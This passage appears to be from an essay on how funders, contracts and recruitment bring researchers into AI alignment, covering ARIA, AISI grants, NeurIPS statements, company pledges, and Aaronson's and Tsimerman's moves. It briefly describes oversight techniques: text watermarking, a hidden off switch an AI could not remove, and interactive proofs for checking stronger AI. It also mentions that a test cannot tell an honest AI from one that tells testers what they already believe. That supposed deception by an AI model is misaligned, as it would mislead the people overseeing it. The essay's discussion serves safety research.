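The critic also objected to asking applicants for a technical specification of their research, arguing that the field needs ideas that nobody can specify yet. The critic wanted funders to tell students outright that journals, conferences and professors cannot judge success, because no academic institution is aimed at the core problems. Without that assurance, a fellow who spent the year discovering that an approach was confused will find it harder to write the annual report than a fellow who published three papers.

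The institute's own list of results gives some support to this worry. It consists of papers, many with the conference that accepted them and whether the fellow presented a talk or a poster. Eleven of them come from the laboratory of Zhijing Jin, a former fellow who is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. Some are about making language models safer, while others examine the models' political biases or how content moderation differs between countries. This may all be good research, and the laboratory presumably has other aims and other funders. But a reader can only tell from the list how academia judged the work, and not whether it reduced existential risk.

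Defenders of doctoral study answer that it already offers unusual freedom. They say a student with guaranteed funding and a hands-off adviser has time to try two or more risky ideas, and learns to explain them to other researchers. The critic replied that this would work only for people who could ignore the opinions of everyone around them, including their adviser.

Under a second condition, fellows agree to donate half of their gross pay to charity, including half of any shares, if within two years of finishing they join a company that is racing to build very general AI and is not pushing for strong binding regulation. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as such companies, and includes their safety teams.

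The pledge makes the best-paid alternative to academic or nonprofit work less attractive, so it may keep some people in those jobs longer. It may also put off students who want to keep their options open. The published terms include no audit or penalty, so the institute depends mainly on fellows' honesty. The institute is not accepting applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme, and it has not said whether or when the fellowships will return.

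### ARIA's contracts with mathematicians

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky and ambitious research, set more detailed terms for its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan was for people to describe the relevant part of the world in mathematics and state what counts as harm. AI would then produce a controller, for instance for a power grid, with a proof that it was safe enough. People rarely know exactly how the world behaves, so the proof has to cover a whole class of possible models:

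P_M(harm) ≤ ε for every model M in the class

Here P_M(harm) is the probability of harm if model M is correct, and ε is the largest probability that society accepts. Suppose engineers have three models of electricity demand and will accept a 1% chance of a blackout. A controller fails if its chance of causing a blackout is 0.2%, 0.5% and 1.4% under the three models, even though the average is 0.7%.

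No existing mathematical language could express all the models ARIA wanted, so it sought theorists to design one. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered up to £3.5 million for the first year, divided among 10 to 16 projects, or about £220,000–350,000 each. Applicants chose their own problem within the subject and defined it with criteria that a computer could in principle check. They also had to explain how the work differed from the research they would do without ARIA's money.

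The last requirement is the most direct defence against relabelling in any of these schemes. Its weakness is that only the applicant knows what they would otherwise have done. Still, a mathematician who has to describe two research plans will find it harder to pass off one as the other, and reviewers can compare the answer with the mathematician's recent papers.

ARIA otherwise gave theorists a lot of freedom. They proposed their own tests of success, such as proving that a construction has three particular properties. If the problem turned out to be badly posed or intractable, they could change it after talking to the programme director. ARIA was also willing to pay for more than 80% of a senior academic's time, which would free them from most other duties.

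ARIA planned to survey the researchers confidentially twice a year about whether they used each other's results and how well they collaborated. It wanted to approximate each project's Shapley value, a game-theoretic measure of how much one participant contributes to a group. Suppose one mathematician's definitions are worth £20,000 alone, a colleague's theorem is worth nothing alone, and together they are worth £100,000. The definitions add £20,000 if they come first and £100,000 if they come second, so their Shapley value is the average, £60,000. The theorem adds nothing if it comes first and £80,000 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is £40,000.

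Nobody can put such prices on unfinished mathematics, so ARIA had to rely on colleagues' opinions. This is probably better than counting papers, because colleagues know whether a definition helped them. But it favours work that others can use soon.

One of ARIA's selection criteria was "intrinsic motivation" to work on the project, so it tried to find people who wanted to do the work before binding them to do it. It did not expect its contracts to create enthusiasm, and they mostly direct existing interest toward useful work. This approach is compatible with the advice Yudkowsky received about Tao.

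### A contract that the funder cancelled

A later part of the programme was supposed to go much further. In *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA offered £18 million to a single nonprofit that would develop the machine learning until the end of 2027. The winner would have to report against technical milestones and raise at least £3.6 million from other sources. ARIA barred universities and for-profit companies from hosting the work because it did not expect them to meet its governance and security standards, although either could set up a separate nonprofit.

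ARIA never made the award. It had set out to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple says he thought it more likely than not that he would select no team. AI had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the AI capabilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway. When a colleague asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", he quickly agreed.

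The programme's purpose then changed. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, explains in the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that ARIA moved the £18 million into mathematical and software tools. ARIA had originally hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be released only through systems that check its output. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

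ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page lists eight new cybersecurity projects and says the theorists' contracts, funding and objectives have not changed. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks, but let existing ones finish. Organisations building the tools had less secure funding from the start. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes £14.2 million for three to six teams over 27 to 30 months, with a decision after the first year on whether to continue.

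Newer contracts require results much sooner. Under the current call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding pages, teams work in eight-week sprints to build secure software with proofs that a computer can check, and a separate team attacks the software. ARIA can easily tell whether a team has completed this well-defined task. The task is also further from the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend, though Ammann hopes the tools will help people oversee AI systems that do research.

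None of the mathematicians broke an agreement. The funder changed the goal for sensible reasons, and the obligation to deliver could not prevent this. A theorist thinking of leaving an established subject should worry about how firmly the funder is committed, since switching takes the same time and effort whether or not the programme survives.

### The Alignment Project's monthly deliverables

In its 2025 call for the Alignment Project, the UK's AISI offered grants that were typically between £50,000 and £1 million. Shortlisted applicants had four weeks to refine their proposals with a research sponsor.

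The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, AISI's parent department, published a model contract for the projects it funds directly. Partners in the coalition may use different terms. On paper, the contract is much stricter than ARIA's arrangement with theorists.

| | ARIA's theory projects | Alignment Project grants from DSIT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports | Brief reports every quarter | Reports and reviews every month |
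| Test of success | Criteria the applicant proposes | Agreed performance measures and deliverables |
| Changing the problem | After discussion with the programme director | Only with the department's written agreement |
| Unsatisfactory progress | Researchers must apply again for a second phase | The department can suspend or end payments and demand money back |

The AI Security Institute pays grants monthly in arrears, on condition that recipients report on milestones. The department can change a project's scope or funding with reasonable written notice, but the recipient may not make changes on its own. If the department decides progress is unsatisfactory, it can ask for all or part of the grant back within 30 days, usually after giving the recipient a chance to fix the problems.

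Suppose a mathematician promises to prove a conjecture about debate between AI systems in six months. The monthly deliverables might be a literature review, two special cases, a draft proof, a full proof and a paper. In the third month the mathematician finds a counterexample. It is useful, perhaps more useful than the proof would have been, but it makes the last three deliverables impossible. A sensible grant manager would agree to new ones. Even so, a researcher who expects to negotiate each change has a reason to promise only what they already know how to do.

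In practice the department may be more flexible than its contract, much of which is standard government protection against fraud and waste. The day-to-day contact is a research lead at AISI, who will probably understand why a conjecture failed. AISI also offers each project an expert to discuss ideas with for its duration. For someone new to alignment, regular conversations with that expert could do more to prevent drift than any list of deliverables.

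The contract binds researchers less than its length suggests. Either side can end it with 30 working days' notice, about six weeks. The recipient is an institution, often a university, so the researcher whose ideas the department wants may not be a party to the agreement. A professor who loses interest can leave the project to a postdoc and still attend the monthly meetings.

The fund grew from £15 million at its launch in July 2025 to more than £27 million. The UK AI Security Institute had expected to reopen applications in summer 2026 but no longer does. A researcher who changed subject for a first grant now has to hope that one of the institute's other academic grants will suit them.

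### The NeurIPS impact statements

Professional rules can reach researchers who never apply for safety funding. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and possible consequences for society, both harmful and beneficial. The requirement covered much more than alignment, but it is the best-known attempt to make the whole field write about the dangers of its work.

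The rule was easy to satisfy. The organisers told researchers submitting theoretical papers that they could simply state that the work had no foreseeable consequences for society. Reviewers checked whether a statement was adequate, but the conference did not reject papers solely for a poor statement. A separate ethics review could lead to rejection if the research itself raised serious concerns.

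Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all the papers at the 2020 conference. Their study, *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), examines how authors' willingness to discuss harms varied with their subject, location and type of employer. They concluded that a rule of this kind needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of the statements closely and found that some were much more specific than others. Authors wrote about privacy, bias, jobs and the environment, and some suggested ways to reduce the harms.

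The rule did produce disclosure. But the conference received more than 9,000 submissions, so if each statement took two hours, authors spent a total of about nine working years on them. That time could not have produced nine years' worth of research, because it was split into two-hour pieces, each done by a different person just before a deadline. A rule that made every author write a paragraph on alignment would have the same problem.

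In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Authors answer questions such as whether they have discussed the limits of their work and its possible harms, and whether others can reproduce it. They can answer "no" if they explain why. The organisers have since made the checklist compulsory and reject papers without it. They can enforce this strictly because anyone can see whether a checklist is there.

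It would be unfair to judge the statements only by whether they led to new research. Some authors may have noticed a danger they had never considered, and students may have learned that such questions are a normal part of the job.

### What companies promise

AI companies have far more money than any conference or grant-maker, so some researchers want them to spend a fixed share of it on safety. In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 colleagues called on major companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. *Science* published the proposal in 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. It was a recommendation, and companies were not obliged to follow it.

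Making this proposal a legal duty would require a definition of safety spending. A company required to spend $3 billion of its $9 billion research budget on safety could report $500 million for alignment research, $1 billion for training its models to refuse dangerous requests, and $1.5 billion for making them follow instructions more reliably. An auditor could confirm every payment, but the company would have spent most of the $1.5 billion anyway because customers want models that follow instructions.

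A company would find it harder to relabel its spending if the law made it pay outside researchers, because the money would have to leave the company and someone else would choose the projects. The researchers could still drift to other problems or relabel their own work, and the requirement could easily raise salaries more than it raised the number of people able to do the research.

OpenAI made a more specific promise in July 2023, when it said that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to aligning AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the new Superalignment team. The promise committed OpenAI to supporting its own staff rather than outsiders, but it was still the clearest test of whether a leading company would reserve a share of its scarce computing power for alignment.

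The promise covered only chip time secured "to date", so it was smaller than it sounded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 million hours of chip time by July 2023. It would then have owed the team 20 million hours. If it used 100, 200, 400 and 800 million hours over the next four years, the team's share would be only 1.3% of that total.

OpenAI apparently did not deliver even the smaller amount on schedule. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had never given the team anything close to 20% and had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. By then Sutskever and Leike had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Outsiders had no way to check the allocation, and OpenAI faced no penalty beyond bad publicity.

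This failure is weak evidence about whether an obligation can produce insight, because the team did not get the resources. Its members still published research during its roughly ten months, including a study of whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. OpenAI also set up a $10 million grant programme for outside researchers in December 2023, with support from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

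Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had announced the Frontier Model Forum's voluntary fund for outside research that October. It began with more than $10 million, some of it from philanthropists. If the four companies together spent $10 billion a year on AI research, the whole fund would equal 0.1% of one year's spending, compared with the third that Bengio and Hinton asked for.

In 2026 OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, according to the British government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft also contributed support. OpenAI's share is about a fifth of the £27 million total, enough for around a dozen projects of average size. This cash gift avoids the main weakness of the 2023 promise because somebody else runs the fund, so OpenAI's managers do not have to approve each request. However, it is a single donation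 and does not oblige OpenAI to give again.

Legal duties on companies have so far had more to do with disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law does not require developers to fund research, but knowing what the companies are doing may help outside researchers choose useful problems.

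### Telling Tao that safety is more pressing

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind tried to persuade Tao to work on alignment, without any contract. He has said in an interview that as AI nears a dangerous level, developers may need to stop improving its performance and analyse it in fine detail, perhaps proving things about it mathematically. He thinks the world's greatest minds should then be working on the problem. He told Tao that the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, might be the best thing to work on in the subject, but that "actually this is more pressing".

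Hassabis compared his plan to assembling the Avengers, a team of comic-book superheroes. The plan was for a later stage of AI development, so it is unclear whether he asked Tao to change his work right away. The appeal did not oblige Tao to do anything, and he continued to work mainly on mathematics, including ways of using AI to do it. One conversation is weak evidence about moral appeals in general. Tao might have agreed that safety was more important but thought he had no special talent for it.

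Scientists sometimes change subject because they think a problem is urgent. In 2020 researchers from many fields turned to Covid-19 within months, and few of them had a contract that required it. They could see the emergency, and many could contribute with methods they already used, such as modelling an epidemic or sequencing a virus. Hill, Yin and colleagues found that people who moved to Covid-19 still faced the pivot penalty, the disadvantage of being new to a field.

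Physicists joined the Manhattan Project partly because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. They also had a laboratory, colleagues they admired and a problem that many of them found fascinating. Demis Hassabis seems to want a similar institution. *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, a listener's notes on a later interview, records his view that a "CERN for AI" would be the best way to improve safety in the last few years before very general AI.

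CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, attracts physicists with a particle collider that no university could build, not by appealing to their sense of duty. An international AI laboratory could similarly offer outside researchers access to the most capable models and the people who trained them, which is hard to get elsewhere. Hassabis's comparison with CERN is therefore more promising as a model for making the work attractive than as a moral appeal.

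### A sabbatical without conditions

The opposite approach is to offer a sabbatical among alignment researchers and require nothing in return. This can cost much less than a contract. The professor in the earlier example needed $480,000 to spend a year on an alignment problem that did not interest them. If they could continue their own research on sabbatical, they would probably accept their current salary of $200,000.

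Suppose a funder offers this sabbatical to 20 professors, at a cost of $4 million. Some become interested in alignment and work on it for another five years at the same salary. The cost per year of that work depends on how many stay.

| Professors who stay | Years of alignment work | Cost per year, including salary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 20 | 5 | $1,000,000 |
| 2 of 20 | 10 | $600,000 |
| 4 of 20 | 20 | $400,000 |

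The sabbatical costs less than the contract only if more than about one in seven professors stays. But those who stay will be working on a problem they chose, so their years may be worth more, and they are less likely to switch to other problems when the funder stops monitoring them. Nobody knows what proportion would stay. Only a few participants in MIRI's workshops did, though those workshops lasted days rather than a year.

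*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) provides some evidence that freedom improves research. It compares biologists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished recipients of NIH grants. The institute, an American charity, gives researchers long-term support, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure, whereas the NIH grants had shorter review cycles and defined the expected results in advance. The Howard Hughes scientists published high-impact papers at a much higher rate and explored more new lines of research.

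The Howard Hughes evidence counts against requiring monthly deliverables from theorists, but it does not show that freedom would lead anyone to work on alignment. The institute let its scientists explore wherever they liked and was content with any important discovery in biology, whereas an alignment funder wants discoveries about one problem.

Freedom also suits some people better than others. A grant-maker in the discussion of doctoral fellowships doubted that young researchers should get one to three years of money with no questions asked if they lacked mentors, useful feedback or access to advanced AI models. A senior mathematician knows how to organise a research programme but may never look at alignment without a push. ARIA's terms for theorists are a reasonable compromise between a sabbatical and a strict contract, because researchers can change the problem but must explain the change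 to somebody who understands the goal.

### When obligations have produced inventions

Requiring people to solve a problem can sometimes produce the insight needed to solve it. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90% within a few years. The companies protested that they did not know how, and regulators postponed some of the deadlines, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. Congress had set a limit that anyone could measure at the exhaust pipe and left engineers to work out how to meet it.

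An even harsher example comes from the Soviet Union, where the secret police made imprisoned engineers work in special design bureaus. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev produced the Tu-2, a successful bomber, while he was a prisoner. He was working in his own field on a familiar kind of problem, and a test flight would show whether he had succeeded. Still, the case shows that people can do inventive work when forced to.

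Both obligations worked because someone could measure the result. A government could do the same with AI by forbidding a company to release a system until it passes a safety test, and letting the company work out how to pass. This could produce advances against dangers that testers can observe, such as a model that helps attackers break into computer networks. It would work less well for eliciting latent knowledge, because testers could not tell an honest AI from one that tells them what they already believe.

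## Who took up the work: senior recruits, newcomers and AI systems

A few senior researchers have taken up alignment voluntarily. The two best known are Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who went to work for OpenAI in 2022, and Jacob Tsimerman, who announced on the day he received the Fields Medal in July 2026 that he would join OpenAI too. Both had written about AI risk before OpenAI hired them, so we can see roughly which part of the participation condition changed in each case.

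### Aaronson's price and his condition

Aaronson teaches at the University of Texas at Austin and has spent about 25 years studying what quantum computers can and cannot do. He had known about the alignment community since the mid-2000s but kept his distance. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he explained that he was willing to suppose that a superintelligent AI might kill everyone, but could not see what anybody wanted him to do about it. He thought that a science needs either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory to show researchers when they have gone wrong, and alignment seemed to have neither. He feared that without either, people would work on whatever the field's leaders considered important.

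In 2022 readers of Scott Aaronson's blog asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He provisionally named a price of $500,000 for a year's leave, but said that it wasn't mostly about money. *OpenAI!*, the post announcing his move to OpenAI that June, repeated his main condition: he needed a technical question, however small, that somebody might be able to answer, that interested him, and on which he had an unusual angle. He said he had an "absolutely terrible track record" of working on subjects because he felt he should.

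Jan Leike of OpenAI read the exchange and wrote to ask Aaronson whether he was serious. Aaronson had treated the question as an amusing hypothetical, but after many conversations with Leike and others he decided that he was serious. In their pitch to him, OpenAI's staff said they thought interactive proofs, a central topic in his own subject, were an excellent model for overseeing a powerful AI.

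In an interactive proof, a weak verifier checks the claims of a much more capable prover by asking it questions. Suppose a colour-blind person has two balls, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, secretly swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A friend who can see a difference always answers correctly. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. Repeating the test can therefore convince the colour-blind person of a difference they cannot see, and people would like to be able to check the claims of an AI that knows more than they do in a similar way.

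Aaronson gave up very little to take the job. He took a year's leave, worked mostly from home in Texas, and kept 30% of his time for his students and the quantum computing centre he runs. He planned to go back to quantum computing afterwards. He did not reveal his pay in the announcement, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met his figure.

Aaronson's beliefs had also changed before Leike wrote to him. Researchers could now test ideas about safety on real systems such as GPT-3, an early language model. Paul Christiano, whom Aaronson had taught as an undergraduate at MIT, had laid the foundations of a mathematical theory. Aaronson noticed that he was becoming more optimistic about alignment research just as Yudkowsky was giving up hope.

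Aaronson also admitted he had waited until he could justify the subject to sceptics. He defended the delay by saying he could think of almost no research programmes that had succeeded over decades against opposition from mainstream science. He thought the best time to join a fringe subject may be when one can first see how it will become mainstream. If many senior academics think this way, no affordable salary would have recruited them in 2012, but many could have been hired for much less by 2022.

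### What Aaronson did at OpenAI

Five months into the job, Aaronson had three tests for choosing projects. OpenAI had to be able to use the result in current systems, the project had to address a real safety worry, and theoretical computer science had to have something to contribute. He had been afraid that no project would pass all three.

Aaronson's main project was a watermark for text written by AI. A language model writes by repeatedly assigning probabilities to possible next words and picking one at random. He proposed making the choice with a function whose results look random to anyone without the secret key.

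Suppose the model has two equally likely words to choose from. The secret function gives each word a number between 0 and 1, and the program picks the word with the higher number. Each word still comes up half the time, so the quality of the writing doesn't change. But the higher of two random numbers is two-thirds on average, while the numbers for a human's words would average one-half. Over 300 such choices, a human's text would average more than 0.6 only about one time in a billion, whereas watermarked text almost always would. Anyone with the key can therefore identify the AI's text. The general method also works when the words aren't equally likely.

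The watermark survives small edits but not a thorough paraphrase by another AI. Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, built a working prototype that gave a reasonable signal from only a few hundred words or word fragments.

Aaronson also worked on two ideas more closely connected to superintelligent AI. One was to use cryptography to hide an off switch inside a neural network, so that the AI could not find and remove it without rebuilding itself from scratch. The other was a theory of learning when a wrong guess is fatal. He called this "Minesweeper learning", after the computer game in which players must work out which squares are safe to click.

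In their weekly calls, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, encouraged Aaronson's projects but said he most wanted a mathematical definition of goodness, or of an AI loving humanity. Aaronson kept thinking about it but found it hard to make progress on questions that large. He worked on problems he could solve instead, which an outside critic might call drift. But Sutskever had no idea how to start on a definition of goodness either, so it is hard to say what Aaronson should have done differently.

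OpenAI never deployed the watermark. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the written version of an October 2025 talk, Aaronson said the company worried, among other things, that customers would dislike it and move to a competitor. Google DeepMind uses a very similar method but gives few people access to the detection tool. Some of Aaronson's colleagues in alignment were not very interested in watermarking because they cared about superintelligence, not students cheating on essays. He replied that watermarking raises the deeper question of whether one can mark an AI so that people can always recognise its output.

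He said that progress in alignment had been almost entirely empirical. After several years, he said, he still had no systematic answer to what theorists could do, only a collection of problems where theory had helped or plausibly might.

Aaronson stayed in the field, though. His one-year leave became two, and as it was ending he wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* (May 2024) that mostly avoiding the subject for 15 years had been a "huge mistake". He then won a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving to build a group in Texas that applies theory to alignment, and he has asked people in the field to send the group problems.

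One of the group's results concerns a conjecture of Christiano's about neural networks with a property that a random network would almost never have, such as never giving a certain kind of bad output. He conjectured that there is always a short explanation that lets someone check, with high confidence, that the network has the property. Aaronson and an undergraduate, John Dunbar, worked out for which random networks the question makes sense, though they did not settle the conjecture. They found that in very wide networks, the outputs for different inputs become nearly unrelated only if the function that each neuron applies averages zero over inputs drawn from a bell curve. Many researchers would consider this a small step, but the question it addresses came from alignment.

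Aaronson's leave resembled the sabbatical discussed earlier, except that he had an employer and some direction. It turned a part-time visitor into someone who was still recruiting students to alignment three years later. This result is encouraging, but he had also said in advance what would interest him.

### Tsimerman's reasons

Tsimerman, a 38-year-old professor at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal for work linking number theory and geometry. He had already turned down a well-paid career in finance. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) reports that he spent two months at the trading firm Jane Street as a graduate student and worked part-time for another investment firm. He liked the hard problems and clever colleagues but preferred academic research because the projects were longer and "freer".

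His concern about AI predates the job. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sorted the ways AI might lead to the death of all or almost all humans into five categories, which they say cover every possible case. They wanted to answer people who ask how AI could cause extinction, and to build public support for preventing it.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous 80-year-old problem about points in a plane. Tsimerman was one of nine mathematicians who checked the proof. He said he had once tried the same idea but gave up because it was taking too long, according to *菲尔兹奖得主Jacob Tsimerman宣布加盟OpenAI安全部门* (2026), published by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

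By July, Tsimerman expected AI to be "better than mathematicians at doing math within two years". He had stopped taking graduate students because he did not know what to do with one who was not strongly motivated by AI, and he worried that the career they were training for might not exist. He told Quanta that mathematicians could help explain how groups of AI agents behave, and could prove that these complex systems will not act in unintended ways. He wanted proofs because, he said, the stakes are so high that "we need a very high level of assurance".

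He gave two more reasons after his announcement. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*, citing an interview with the *Toronto Star*, reports that he considers AI safety the most important question of our time and thinks an AI company is the best place for him to work on it. He also publicly welcomed an open letter in which AI company employees asked the US government to help make it possible to slow or pause AI development.

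AI had also made his old job less attractive. Tsimerman has said that he most loves solving hard problems before anyone else does. In a post from May, quoted in Chinese translation in 量子位's *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026), he wrote that most of his field is organised around one unsolved problem, the Zilber–Pink conjecture. If someone proved a general form of it, his main research area would disappear, and everyone in it would have to find new problems. Such events used to be rare, but he now had reason to think an AI might produce such a proof at any time.

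Cohen (2026) reports in *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI*, a *Wall Street Journal* profile, that Tsimerman is on leave from Toronto and wants to apply the formal language and verification methods of mathematics to AI. Jaimungal (2026), who interviewed him ten days after the award, also describes the move as temporary and says that Tsimerman was grieving when he made it.

His pay is not public. 虎嗅网 puts pay for senior scientists at leading AI companies at $500,000 to $1.5 million a year, compared with $150,000 to $350,000 for tenured professors, so he probably got a large raise. But he had already passed up high pay in finance, so money alone is unlikely to explain the decision. One mathematician who knows him a little suggested in an online discussion that he likes to try new things, and might find the technicalities of AI safety boring within two years. Nobody seems to have published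 an account of his work at OpenAI.

### What the two cases say about hiring

| What might have changed | Aaronson in 2022 | Tsimerman in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in the danger | Took it more seriously after seeing GPT-3 | Had already co-written a paper about extinction |
| Interest in the work | Rose when OpenAI offered questions close to his own subject | Already high; hoped to use proofs |
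| Pay | Named $500,000 but said other things mattered more | Probably a large raise |
| Reputation | The subject had become respectable | Had just won the top prize in his field |
| Outside option | Largely unchanged | Expected AI to overtake mathematicians soon |
| Switching cost | Low: on leave, with 30% of his time kept free | Reduced by taking leave |

Tsimerman's move disproves the claim that nobody can hire a mathematician of Tao's standing to work on safety. Yudkowsky's advisers reportedly made a narrower claim, about problems that do not interest the person, and the move doesn't disprove that. Tsimerman had published on the danger ten months before he announced the job, so OpenAI was hiring a mathematician who was interested in the problem, much as Huawei did with Lafforgue.

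Aaronson's case is harder for the advisers to explain, because his interest depended a good deal on what the recruiter offered and when, and they seem to have treated interest as a fixed fact about a person. He had heard the arguments for more than 15 years and declined to act on them, so before 2022 a recruiter could reasonably have listed him as uninterested. Better evidence and a question in his own subject changed his mind.

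Still, Aaronson was probably one of the easiest senior theorists to persuade. He had interacted with Yudkowsky for years, had a former student at the centre of the field, and had publicly offered his terms. Nobody has published a list of the theorists who received a similar letter and said no, so we can infer little about the success rate from two successes.

Neither case shows that senior recruits can solve the central problems. Pessimists expected brilliant outsiders to do clever work near the problem, and Aaronson's lack of a systematic answer after several years is mild evidence for their view. The evidence would be stronger if specialists who had spent their careers on alignment had found such an answer.

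A famous recruit may also help bring in other people. Critics asked whether OpenAI had hired Aaronson mainly so it could mention his name, and he admitted he could not prove otherwise. Tsimerman seems to be using his name deliberately. The day after his announcement, he mentioned his new publicity to Understanding AI (*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*), and according to 虎嗅网 he is compiling resources for mathematicians who want to move into AI.

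Tao could have a larger effect of this kind. He spoke about AI at the same congress the day after Tsimerman's announcement, and he has generally presented it as a powerful assistant for mathematicians. One researcher told Coda Story anonymously that "the social pressure to agree with Terry Tao is really strong". If so, Tao might contribute more to an alignment problem by saying it was worth attempting, and so recruiting other mathematicians, than by working on it himself for a year.

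### Mathematicians with a weaker outside option

For most of the time since 2012, a good mathematician who turned down alignment work could return to a secure and enjoyable job. By mid-2026, many mathematicians no longer believed such jobs would last. In 2025, AI still struggled with some high-school competition problems, and a year later it was settling questions that specialists had worked on for decades.

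In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* (August 2026), Aaronson listed some recent results, including ten more open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that an internal OpenAI model had solved. He thought it was "pretty clearly the last year" of research in these subjects as people had known it. He had spent much of the preceding weeks teaching theoretical computer science to 11- and 12-year-olds, with pencils and whiteboards, and wondering whether he would want the great open problems solved if that meant the end of mathematics as a human practice.

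The number theorist Ken Ono had a similar experience earlier. He told Physics Today that he became depressed when he saw that an AI model had read all his papers and could quickly do what had been his "bread and butter". He took some comfort that the last 3–5% of a proof still needed an original argument or a hard calculation, but began to wonder whether his career now consisted only of finding problems. In December 2025, he left a tenured chair at the University of Virginia for Axiom Math, a company one of his students had founded to build AI for mathematics.

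Ono's move shows why alignment organisations may not benefit when a researcher's current job becomes less attractive. The uninterested professor in the earlier example valued their job at $400,000 a year, including $150,000 for enjoyment and $50,000 for career value, and needed $480,000 to leave it. If AI halves the enjoyment and removes the career value, the job is worth $275,000 to them and the pay they need to leave falls to $355,000.

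But a professor's outside option is their best alternative, which may not be their old job. Suppose an AI company offers the same professor $600,000 to make its models better at mathematics. If the professor is indifferent between the two kinds of work, the alignment organisation now has to match the $600,000. AI has made mathematicians more willing to leave their universities, but it has also given alignment organisations richer competitors in hiring them. OpenAI and other large companies can benefit from both changes because they can pay safety hires as much as they pay other researchers, but a small nonprofit usually cannot match those salaries.

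Mathematicians who join these companies may not have thought about safety. In July 2026 an academic mathematician wrote in an online discussion that leading colleagues were going to OpenAI without having considered the risk of human extinction for even five minutes. This is one person's impression, but it fits the surveys described earlier, in which many AI researchers knew little about the basic arguments. Mathematicians have had less reason than AI researchers to learn them.

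The same mathematician had talked to colleagues about the arguments for AI catastrophe. In 2026 they still reacted with disbelief, as they had a year earlier, but then asked what they should do with their lives. Private conversations had led about 20 of them to put the chance of catastrophe above 5%. The mathematician thought this had worked because they were friends or students, and doubted it would work with strangers. Getting them to work on alignment was a secondary aim. It seemed much easier to persuade people not to take a job that speeds up AI than to direct them to a useful problem.

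Another participant was wary of recruiting large numbers of mathematicians. The first people to enter the field had noticed the danger early, and the participant thought that each later wave understood the overall situation less well and might do harm by accident. Someone replied that most fields manage this by having a few people with good judgement direct many people with technical skill, and that the real failure was being unable to attract the technical people. The earlier evidence on drift suggests that directing recruits is difficult, especially once their employer has a product to improve.

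If Tsimerman is right that AI will do mathematics better than people within two years, a mathematician who spends a year learning about alignment will have about one year left to prove things that AI cannot. After that, mathematicians will be useful mainly for deciding what is worth proving and checking whether a theorem means what people think it means.

### Training newcomers instead

Alignment organisations can avoid most of these difficulties by training people who have not yet chosen a subject. Students have little reputation to lose, only modest alternatives, and often a strong interest in the problem, so a small stipend may be enough to recruit them.

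The best-known training programme is MATS, which started in Berkeley in 2021 and has taken several hundred people. It pays them to spend about three months doing research under an experienced mentor, and some get extensions. In 2024 MATS published a survey of people from its first four rounds. Of those who answered, 49% were working on alignment for an organisation and another 29% were doing so independently. But only 46% of the former participants answered, so the proportion of all of them working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were, to 90%, if all of them were. People who had left the field probably had less reason to reply.

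Even 36% is far better than anyone has achieved by talking to established academics. But MATS applicants already want to work on alignment, and some would have entered the field anyway. Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place would show how much difference the training makes.

AI companies also use fellowships to find staff. Anthropic has said that more than 40% of the first group in its fellowship later joined the company full-time. The Alignment Research Center is more interested in theorists. In late 2025 it was offering ten-week visits to people with a strong mathematical background, mainly graduate students and postdocs, and hoped to make full-time offers to those who fitted in well. A short visit lets both sides see whether the person enjoys the work, which is hard to tell from an application.

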